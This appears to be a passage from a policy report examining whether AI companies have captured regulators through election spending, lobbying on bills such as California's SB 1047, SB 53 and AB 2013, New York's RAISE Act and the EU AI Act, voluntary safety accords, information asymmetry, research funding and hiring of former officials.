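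Such threats can be cheap. At $8 million a race, the sum spent against Bores, a network with $100 million could attack about a dozen of the 535 members of Congress. An ordinary member therefore has little to fear, but perhaps only twenty would ever consider leading a serious AI bill, and each of them would have good reason to worry. These are Wilson's entrepreneurs, on whom a diffuse public depends, and they are few enough that one rich network can threaten them all.

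There isn't much evidence that deterrence has worked, though the argument is plausible. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, and about half of them aim to reduce its harms, although introducing a bill takes little effort and doesn't show that anyone fought for it. Lasher hardened his position after watching what happened to Bores. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate seat, called for a ban on superintelligent AI three weeks before the vote. A threat also depends on reputation. White thinks that much of the crypto network's leverage came from legislators' fear of it, and that they fear it less after its defeats in 2026. The same should apply to Leading the Future, which ended the campaign with just over $20 million left.

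Gifts to the executive are harder to dismiss. The Campaign Legal Center's study says the industry courted the incoming Trump administration from late 2024 and turned to Congress only afterwards. Technology companies and executives gave millions of dollars to the president's inauguration and to his rebuilding of the White House East Wing. The Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the president's super PAC, as much as they gave to Leading the Future. Because the president already holds office, a donor to MAGA Inc. does not need to defeat a candidate to gain influence.

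The administration has since cancelled safety rules from the Biden years, tried to override state AI laws, and approved sales of advanced chips to China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI. Issue One also reports that the White House stepped in to spare Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on children's safety in July 2026. This was an identifiable favour to two companies that had given money, and the public had an obvious interest in hearing the executives' answers.

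But as with the oil executives at Mar-a-Lago, a favourable decision after a gift doesn't show that the gift caused it. The Republican platform of July 2024 already included a promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, before most of these donations. Andreessen was an adviser and political ally of Trump as well as a donor. The industry hasn't got everything it wanted, either. In October 2026 the administration's AI task force commissioned a report on the technology's risks and began work on a system for reporting incidents.

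Companies seem to have concluded that lobbying is a better use of their money than election spending. In the quarter when Leading the Future reported no new donations, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia increased their lobbying by more than a fifth. Culpepper would expect this, since meeting with a committee's staff does not draw attention to an issue the way an attack advertisement does.

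## How have AI companies changed the text of AI laws?

AI companies have helped weaken several AI laws, and in a few cases the final text follows a named company's written request. They have also lost some of their biggest fights, including the one in Congress over preemption. No case fully meets Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires proof that an industry deliberately and effectively pushed policy away from a defined public interest. California's law on training data comes closest.

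Changes to a bill are easier to trace than the effects of election spending. Legislatures publish successive drafts, and companies often put their requests in letters or formal comments, so anyone can compare a request with the next draft. A match is good evidence of influence, but sponsors also amend bills to save money, to win over a governor, and sometimes to fix real problems that critics pointed out.

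### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models. It would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes, such as a biological weapons attack, and to keep the ability to shut a model down. Later drafts added a yearly outside audit. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen the rules, and the attorney general could have sued a company for breaking them even if no harm had yet occurred.

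In July 2024 Anthropic told the legislature it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. It wanted the bill to create no new agency and to penalise companies for causing a catastrophe instead of policing their precautions in advance. In August an Assembly committee removed the agency from the bill and limited most penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. It also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", a looser and more familiar legal standard. Wiener said the amendments addressed Anthropic's main concerns, though he had not accepted every request. Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

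Anthropic's letter, the amendments and the sponsor's account all agree, so the company's influence is about as clear as such influence gets. It is much less clear whether the public lost by it. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that a new agency might lock in bad ones. But the threat of a penalty is a weak deterrent against an accident so large that the company could never pay for it. The amended bill would still have been the strictest AI safety law in the United States, so any capture was weak.

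OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed even the amended version. In an August 2024 letter, OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California, and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people would use them, and might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

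Technology companies had made a similar argument, that governments should regulate uses of AI and not the models themselves. Some academics had made it too, and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also urged a veto. California collects a great deal of tax from technology companies and their employees, which gives any governor a reason to side with the companies even if they don't lobby. The companies got the veto they wanted, but nobody has shown that their lobbying caused it.

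Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they recommended that developers disclose more about safety, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, largely followed this advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and can be fined for not following that framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

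SB 1047 would have regulated what developers do, while SB 53 mostly regulates what they disclose. SB 53 also has smaller penalties, capped at $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could have cost a company up to 10 per cent of what it spent on computing power to train the model, or up to $10 million if it spent $100 million.

In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes only a small part of this request. It lets state officials accept a federal rule in place of California's only for incident reporting, and only if the federal rule is at least as strict.

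SB 53 also lost its requirement for independent audits. A draft from July 2025 required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but Wiener deleted this in September. Technology trade groups had fought compulsory audits in other bills, so they probably influenced the deletion. But Wiener also needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his previous bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September.

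The remaining requirements are a small burden on the big developers, because most of them had already promised at a 2024 international summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of this kind. The law mainly stops them from quietly abandoning the practice, which has some value when competition is fierce. Peltzman's model would also predict a mild rule like this for an industry facing some public pressure.

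### California's training-data law

AI developers guard the details of the text, images and code they train models on, partly because copyright holders might sue them. AB 2013, a California bill introduced in January 2024, was meant to make them disclose more. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) traces how the disclosure requirement shrank as the bill moved through the legislature.

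Early revisions expanded the California bill by adding disclosures about personal information, the size of the training data, and changes developers had made to it. The Assembly's privacy committee considered the requirements modest and argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data an AI product was trained on. The California Labor Federation later supported the bill because employers were starting to use AI to judge workers and job applicants.

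Opponents objected that the bill was technically impractical, used vague terms and gave weak protection to trade secrets. Committee amendments then narrowed the definition of AI and required only "a high-level summary" of the data instead of "a description". After lobbyists argued that disclosure would hurt competition, the Senate's version let developers give general ranges instead of exact numbers of data points, and exempted some uses, such as operating aircraft. A third round of objections led the Senate to limit the bill to generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The Senate also placed the disclosure duty only on a system's original developer, even if another company later modified the system.

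The law took effect in January 2026. To comply, OpenAI published a short document that lists its data sources as publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Nearly any developer could publish the same list. Google posted a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI services, though it acknowledged that its data may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect anyone's personal data or copyright, and they point out that the law has no enforcement provisions.

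Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block even this version, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and to speak against their will. xAI also argues that the law doesn't make clear how consumers would benefit. The amendments strengthened that argument, because a summary vague enough to protect trade secrets is unlikely to help anyone choose between products.

The case fits several parts of the capture test. The legislature's committee defined the public interest as informed purchasing, opponents deliberately lobbied for less disclosure, and the text changed in their favour at each stage. But Shen and colleagues attribute the objections to groups of lobbyists and organisations, not to particular companies, so the law's changes can't be traced to a letter from OpenAI or Google. Some of the objections may also have been sound, because a rival could learn from a detailed account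 of a company's data.

It is also hard to say how much the public lost. Even a full description would not have let an author check whether a model was trained on her book, because the bill never offered a way to search the data itself. The amendments weakened a law that would have fallen short of its larger aims even without them. This looks like weak, corrosive capture, but the evidence of who caused it and how much harm it did is incomplete.

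### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. They would have had to publish a safety protocol, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and refrain from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the deaths of a hundred people. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The sponsors had already dropped a requirement for yearly outside audits.

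Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly criticised the bill that month. He thought some of its definitions were too broad and that multi-million-dollar fines for technical breaches might endanger smaller companies. The second complaint was weak, since a company that has spent $100 million on computing power is not small. The AI Alliance, a trade group whose members include Meta and IBM, opposed the bill as unworkable.

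In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing most of the text of New York's RAISE Act with language from California's SB 53. After negotiating with the sponsors, she signed the Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in early 2026. The amended law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and no longer forbids the release of a dangerous model. The maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger fine is less than 0.6 per cent of any covered company's annual revenue.

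New York's law is still stricter than California's in some respects. It keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California usually allows 15 days, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

The most important change was the removal of the ban. A company can now comply with the law by describing its precautions honestly and following them, however dangerous its model is. This brought the text closer to what the industry wanted, a few weeks after Leading the Future had announced a campaign against Alex Bores, one of the sponsors. But Hochul had other reasons to follow California. Matching state laws are easier to comply with and easier to defend against the charge that states are creating a patchwork. Only days earlier, Trump had signed an order threatening states with lawsuits and the loss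 of federal money. Without evidence of what companies asked Hochul for and how she responded, industry influence is plausible but unproven.

### The European Union's AI Act

The technology industry spends an estimated €151 million ($177 million) a year on lobbying in Brussels, 55 per cent more than in 2021. The estimate comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, and appears in TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026). It covers lobbying on every subject, including privacy and competition, so the amount spent on AI must be much smaller.

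The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated uses of AI. A system that screened job applicants, for example, would count as high-risk and face strict requirements. The draft barely considered general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, from screening applicants to writing poems. When governments and members of the European Parliament began to discuss treating such models as high-risk in themselves, OpenAI sent officials a paper in 2022 arguing against it. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft took a similar position in their lobbying. TIME magazine obtained the paper in 2023 and reported that the Parliament's text did not label general-purpose models as inherently high-risk.

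The European Parliament wanted the EU's AI Act to set binding duties for every "foundation model", including a duty to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had lobbied against binding rules on models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the Act should regulate products rather than the underlying technology.

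Mistral was well connected. Cédric O, one of its advisers and shareholders, had been France's digital minister until 2022, and TechCentral.ie mentions Mensch's close ties to President Emmanuel Macron. But France and Germany also had a national interest in having their own AI industries, and might have taken the same position without much persuading.

The companies lost on the main point. Negotiators agreed in December 2023 that developers of all general-purpose models would have binding duties, such as providing technical documentation and a summary of training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The opponents did win two concessions. The Parliament had wanted the duty to reduce risks to cover all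 general-purpose models, but it applies only to the most capable. Developers of open models are also exempt from much of the paperwork, unless their models are in that group.

Codes of conduct remained, but their role changed. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act's binding duties. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The final version has a shorter compulsory list: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation.

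Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the drafters had held private workshops with developers but not with campaign groups. That is a good reason to suspect influence. There was also a reasonable argument for the change, because a hiring tool can discriminate without being powerful, and the Act deals with such tools separately. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

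Industry had more success in delaying the rules for high-risk uses. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to pause major parts of the Act for two years. In November the Commission proposed to simplify the Act and postpone many of the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the deadline would move from August 2027 to August 2028.

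In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on those later dates, subject to formal votes on both sides. The duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, stayed in place, although the companies had wanted them paused too.

The companies asked for a 24-month delay, and the deal delayed part of what they had asked for by 12 to 16 months. But the European standards bodies had failed to finish the technical standards companies needed in order to know how to comply, and several governments had called for a delay for that reason. The Trump administration was also pressing Europe to loosen its technology rules. A delay until the standards exist could serve the public well. Another delay after the standards were ready would look more like capture.

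### Preemption

Preemption was the companies' most ambitious request because it would have cancelled laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act at once. Companies had asked for it in writing well before Leading the Future began campaigning for it.

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student study by Dinesh from Georgetown University, compares the comments of seven large companies with the finished plan. OpenAI asked the federal government to override state rules on the security of frontier models, and gave SB 1047 as an example. It wanted a voluntary partnership between companies and the government instead. Amazon and Google also asked for federal preemption of state rules, and Microsoft complained about the cost of complying with different rules in different states.

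The plan, published in July 2025, proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. Dinesh argues that such similarities are no coincidence, because agencies must consider the comments they receive. But that duty applies to binding regulations, and the plan was not binding. Trump had also already promised to deregulate AI before any company sent its comments.

Dinesh has better evidence on a less prominent subject. Meta asked for a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centres, and the plan proposed exploring one. Officials are unlikely to have thought of something so specific on their own. Few voters would notice it, so the example fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics well. Dinesh counts export controls as a defeat for the industry because Google, OpenAI and Meta wanted looser limits and the plan called for stronger enforcement. But the administration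 had already scrapped the Biden-era rule that Google and OpenAI complained about, so those two companies had lost less than the plan suggests.

Congress was harder to persuade. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal safety rules. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium. Governors and attorneys general from both parties had objected to it, as had Anthropic, which wanted a federal transparency standard instead. That November, Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass the moratorium (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They tried to attach it to the annual defence bill and failed again.

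Trump then acted alone, through an executive order in December 2025. He set up a team in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with those laws. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so these laws stayed in force unless a court blocked them. The order may still have made some legislators more cautious.

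By June 2026, supporters of preemption in the House were asking for less. A draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years instead of ten (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft made no progress before the elections. By late September, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026), the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

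The Democrats' election gains made preemption on the industry's terms even less likely. The law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to investigate AI companies more closely from January (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Writing for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, Londono points out that any strict AI law would still have to survive Trump's veto (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). Londono hopes this will lead to a mild compromise, but Congress could just as easily pass nothing, which would leave the states in charge.

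The companies' intentions are best documented in the case of preemption. A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them, would have been a strong candidate for regulatory capture. But capture requires a change in policy, and Congress did not make one. The executive order gave companies some of what they wanted, but it also matched the president's long-standing views, so the evidence shows influence at most.

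### The White House Accord

While it fought the states, the administration also made its own safety arrangements with the companies. A draft executive order from May 2026 would have asked developers to give the government access to advanced models 90 days before release. The order Trump signed in June asks for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports a consultant's account that Trump put off signing the 90-day version after pushback from industry, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, his former AI adviser.

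The number changed a lot soon after companies complained about it. If the consultant is right, this is a clear case of influence, but the account is second-hand and names no AI developer. The public may not have needed 90 days, either. A month may be enough to test a model for dangerous abilities, and because cooperation is voluntary, a long wait might persuade companies not to take part.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, along with OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control they promised:

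1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the response.

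The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies were already doing some of what they agreed to, or had already promised to do it. The text leaves open whether the promises will later become law. Signatories and the White House disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts Amodei, who called it only "a start", with Sacks, who treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety.

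The companies had given no dates in September, but they agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. A Reuters story, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) give the same deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how and when it will introduce its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the independent board committee. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the deadlines requires a company to publish the auditors' findings.

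Each company hires an auditor of its choice and presumably pays the bill. The accord names no auditors (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026). It also doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, *Schellman CEO*, 2026). A company could therefore hire the firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to the risks it manages best, and still keep its promise. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of audit and would gain from formal standards, but her description of these omissions is accurate.

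Publicly traded American companies pay the accountants who audit their books, but those accountants face rules that AI auditors do not. A federal board registers and inspects the accountants, and the law forbids them to sell many other services to the companies they audit. Congress introduced these rules in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and it emerged that its auditor had also earned large consulting fees from it.

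SB 1047 and early drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have made outside audits compulsory. Under the accord, the largest developers have now agreed to audits on terms they mostly set themselves. This may still be a small gain for the public compared with no federal safety rules at all. In September 2026 Congress was deadlocked, and on the day of the signing Trump promised never to stifle the technology. Because no strong federal rule existed to head off, it is harder to argue that the accord was capture, with companies offering weak promises to avoid strong rules.

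The companies' voluntary commitment would become more harmful if they later cited it as a reason to override state laws or reject compulsory audits. It could also cause them trouble. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and state attorneys general. A company that promises an independent audit but hires a friendly auditor might have to explain itself to both.

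| Case | Earlier text or position | What companies asked for | Result | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, amendments | New agency, penalties before harm | Anthropic: no agency, penalties for harm | Agency removed, most penalties limited to harm or imminent threat | Clear influence |
| SB 1047, veto | Binding precautions and yearly audits | OpenAI: leave it to Washington; Google and Meta also opposed | Vetoed | Plausible influence |
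| SB 53 | Audits from 2030 | OpenAI: accept European or federal commitments instead | No audits; federal substitute possible for incident reports only | Partial influence |
| AB 2013 | "A description" of training data | Industry lobbyists: narrower scope, protection for trade secrets | "A high-level summary" | Closest to capture, in a weak form |
| RAISE Act | Ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, fines up to $30 million | Anthropic's Jack Clark: objected to broad definitions and large fines | No ban, fines up to $3 million, new oversight office | Plausible influence |
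| EU rules for general-purpose models | Duty to reduce risks for all foundation models | Mistral: regulate products, not models | Binding duties for all, risk reduction only for the most capable | Influence, but defeat on the main point |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Deadlines of August 2026 and August 2027 | Mistral, Airbus, ASML: two-year pause | 12 to 16 months' delay provisionally agreed | Influence, with other good explanations |
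| Preemption | States free to regulate AI | OpenAI, Google, Amazon: override state laws | Rejected in the Senate 99 to 1; executive order in December 2025 | Failed attempt in Congress, influence at most on the order |
| Pre-release access to models | 90 days in the draft order | Shorter period, according to a consultant; no developer named | About a month | Probable influence, on second-hand evidence |
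| White House Accord | No federal audit requirement | No documented request | Voluntary audits by firms the companies choose | Influence at most |

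## How much do regulators depend on what AI companies tell them?

Regulators depend heavily on AI companies for facts about the newest models, because the companies own the models and usually decide who may examine them. Regulators depend on them much less for published research, which universities and campaign groups cite more freely. Researchers have described many ways companies could use their advantage to influence policy, but the main studies don't measure how much it has changed officials' decisions.

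### What only the developer knows

An official judging whether a model is safe to release needs to know what it can do, what precautions its developer has taken, and how often those precautions fail. The developer has the model, the records of how people use it, and most of the staff who understand both. It can influence the decision by choosing which facts to share, without giving anyone money. Information capture occurs when officials rely on those facts so much that the industry controls the policy.

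Suppose a developer runs 20 tests of whether a new model could help someone make a weapon. Sixteen results are reassuring and four are not. If the developer publishes only ten of the reassuring results, everything it has published is true, and an official who sees nothing else will still think the model is safer than the full results suggest. The official could ask for the other ten results, but only if they know those results exist.

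Wei and colleagues call this information management, and it came up in nine of their 17 interviews with policy experts. One expert pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Others mentioned that companies say nothing about their training data, or that they publicise examples of responsible use. Only one raised the opposite tactic of giving officials more material than they can read.

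A legal paper, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), gives reasons to expect regulatory capture in an industry like AI: the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Climate officials depended less on companies for information, because government scientists could study the atmosphere without Exxon's permission. Nobody outside an AI company can study an unreleased model unless the company lets them.

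Officials should still listen to AI companies, because a rule written without the developers' knowledge might require a test that doesn't work. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime. They mixed real expertise with points that suited the company, and the staff had to tell the two apart.

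### Who decides what the problem is

The experts worried most about agenda-setting, which they identified as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. They identified advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, and academic capture, which is industry influence over university research, in 10.

Companies can set the agenda by choosing how to measure a problem. One researcher complained that developers treat the diversity of people in AI-generated images as the main test of ethics, although it has little to do with AI's effects on jobs or inequality. Companies can also steer a debate into technical detail. The former staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the military always has more of them.

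A company's own practice can also become the default for its industry. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its precautions to what its models can do. Other developers adopted similar documents, and California's SB 53 then required large developers to have one. The approach may still have been a good idea, and Wei and colleagues themselves say that such agenda-setting is not always harmful.

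Wei and colleagues conducted their interviews in January and February 2024, before the AI super PACs existed and most of the growth in AI companies' lobbying occurred. The interviewees came from Congress, universities, think tanks and similar bodies, mostly in the United States, and none worked for an AI developer at the time. They were not chosen at random. The researchers also showed them a table of possible channels of influence before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some answers. Most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured.

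In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for the industry's ideas in what senators said at six hearings on AI oversight, held by a Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted statements from about 15 hours of testimony into themes, and three ideas kept coming up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

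Senators sometimes repeated these ideas with fewer caveats than the witnesses had given. At the first hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

The industry dominated the witness list less than Leach suggests. According to the study's text, ten of the sixteen participants were industry representatives, but its appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight were from the technology industry, and another five had some past or present tie to it. The most extravagant claim came from an academic, Stuart Russell, who valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more and had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development.

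Leach coded the hearings alone, and the method can't show where a senator got an idea. Some senators may have held the idea before the hearings, and a prediction that suits a company can still be right. Blumenthal believed that AI was unstoppable but still wanted to regulate it. In September 2023 he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced models to get a licence from an independent body. But Altman had recommended licensing at the first hearing, so this idea may also have come partly from the industry.

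### What news reports can show

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a private forum where researchers shared stories about AI regulation. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

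They found 249 instances, 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters ones. The most common were attempts to shape public debate, followed by ways of breaking or stretching existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. Sixteen articles contained the argument that regulation stifles innovation.

The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. Researchers who worry about capture tend to share stories about lobbyists, while Reuters covers whatever is newsworthy. The labels were also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately. Before they discussed their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then agreed on a final set, but another pair might well have agreed on a different one.

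Most of the 249 instances would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. A company that copies books without permission may be breaking the law, but copying them does not change a rule or win over a regulator. An executive who says regulation stifles innovation is making an argument, which officials may reject. Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure the extent of capture or its effects on regulation. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency is much stronger than their evidence supports.

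News coverage helps show which tactics companies use in public and how they justify them, but it is a poor guide to what happens in private meetings. If Culpepper is right that business does best on issues few people follow, Reuters will often have missed its biggest successes.

### Who brings evidence to federal agencies

If companies were capturing American agencies by overwhelming them with technical evidence, it might show in the public comments that agencies invite before they issue a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal dockets about AI (the public files on proposed rules or requests for information). They left out form letters and comments shorter than two pages, then used an AI model to extract every source the comments cited.

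Long comments cite more, so they estimated how many sources each kind of commenter would cite at a given length:

expected citations = 4.0 × r × (w / w₀)<sup>1.26</sup>

Here w is the number of words in the comment, w₀ is the length of a typical comment, and r compares the commenter's group with businesses. Doubling a comment's length multiplies the expected citations by about 2.4. At the typical length the last term is 1, which gives these results:

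| Commenter | r | Expected citations |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Businesses cited less than any other kind of organisation, and mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters accounted for more than half of all self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses.

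These results count against the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone. They are weaker evidence on whether agencies depend on companies' private knowledge, because a citation count misses facts that have no published source. For example, a developer might write, without citing a source, that its safeguards stop nearly all misuse, and the agency may have no other source on the question. Trade associations often represent the same companies and cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so some companies may be leaving the documented arguments to their associations.

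Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of this evidence swayed an agency, because many of the dockets have not led to a rule. They cite earlier research on other subjects, which has mixed findings. Work by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love's study of 854 rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discuss a well-funded group's comment so that their rejection of it will stand up in court.

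### Who pays for the research

Industry could also influence officials through university research, and counting citations by who submitted each comment would not reveal it. For example, a professor's comment might cite ten studies, several by people whom AI companies fund.

Ties between academics and technology companies are common. Birhane and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, describe company-sponsored doctorates, joint grant programmes, and academics who draw a company salary while publishing under a university's name. Technology companies also sponsor leading conferences on the harms of algorithms. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues about a small group of people at one of these conferences who were criticising corporate influence. The interviewee asked how many of them had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had.

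Money probably affects which questions researchers study more than it affects what they are allowed to say. Birhane and colleagues, for example, presented their hostile paper at that same conference. But studying the largest models takes computing power that few universities can afford, and a company that lends it can favour projects it finds useful. Companies can also fund academics who already agree with them, which makes those views more prominent without changing any academic's mind.

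Neither Wei and colleagues nor Birhane and colleagues compared the conclusions of industry-funded AI research with those of independent research. Without that comparison, the argument that funding has biased the findings rests largely on the history of other industries, such as tobacco.

### Officials who join AI companies

AI companies have hired from both parties' administrations. In June 2026 OpenAI recruited Dean Ball, an architect of Trump's AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). It later hired Dan Driscoll, two months after he resigned as secretary of the Army. *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (Eastmoney, 2026) counts at least three former Trump officials whom OpenAI had hired by October, and at least two whom Anthropic had appointed that year, one of them to its board. In September the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group,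 last updated its list of Biden officials who now work for the industry (Beaty, 2026, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*).

Dardari (2026), writing for the same group in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, argues that these hires help companies obtain lax rules and lucrative contracts. This could happen because former officials know whom to call and how an agency makes decisions, or because serving officials who hope for a job go easy on a future employer. Wei and colleagues report a suggestive case in which a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, went to work for Microsoft. The company became the only one with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI, though this may also reflect its position as one of the largest companies in the field.

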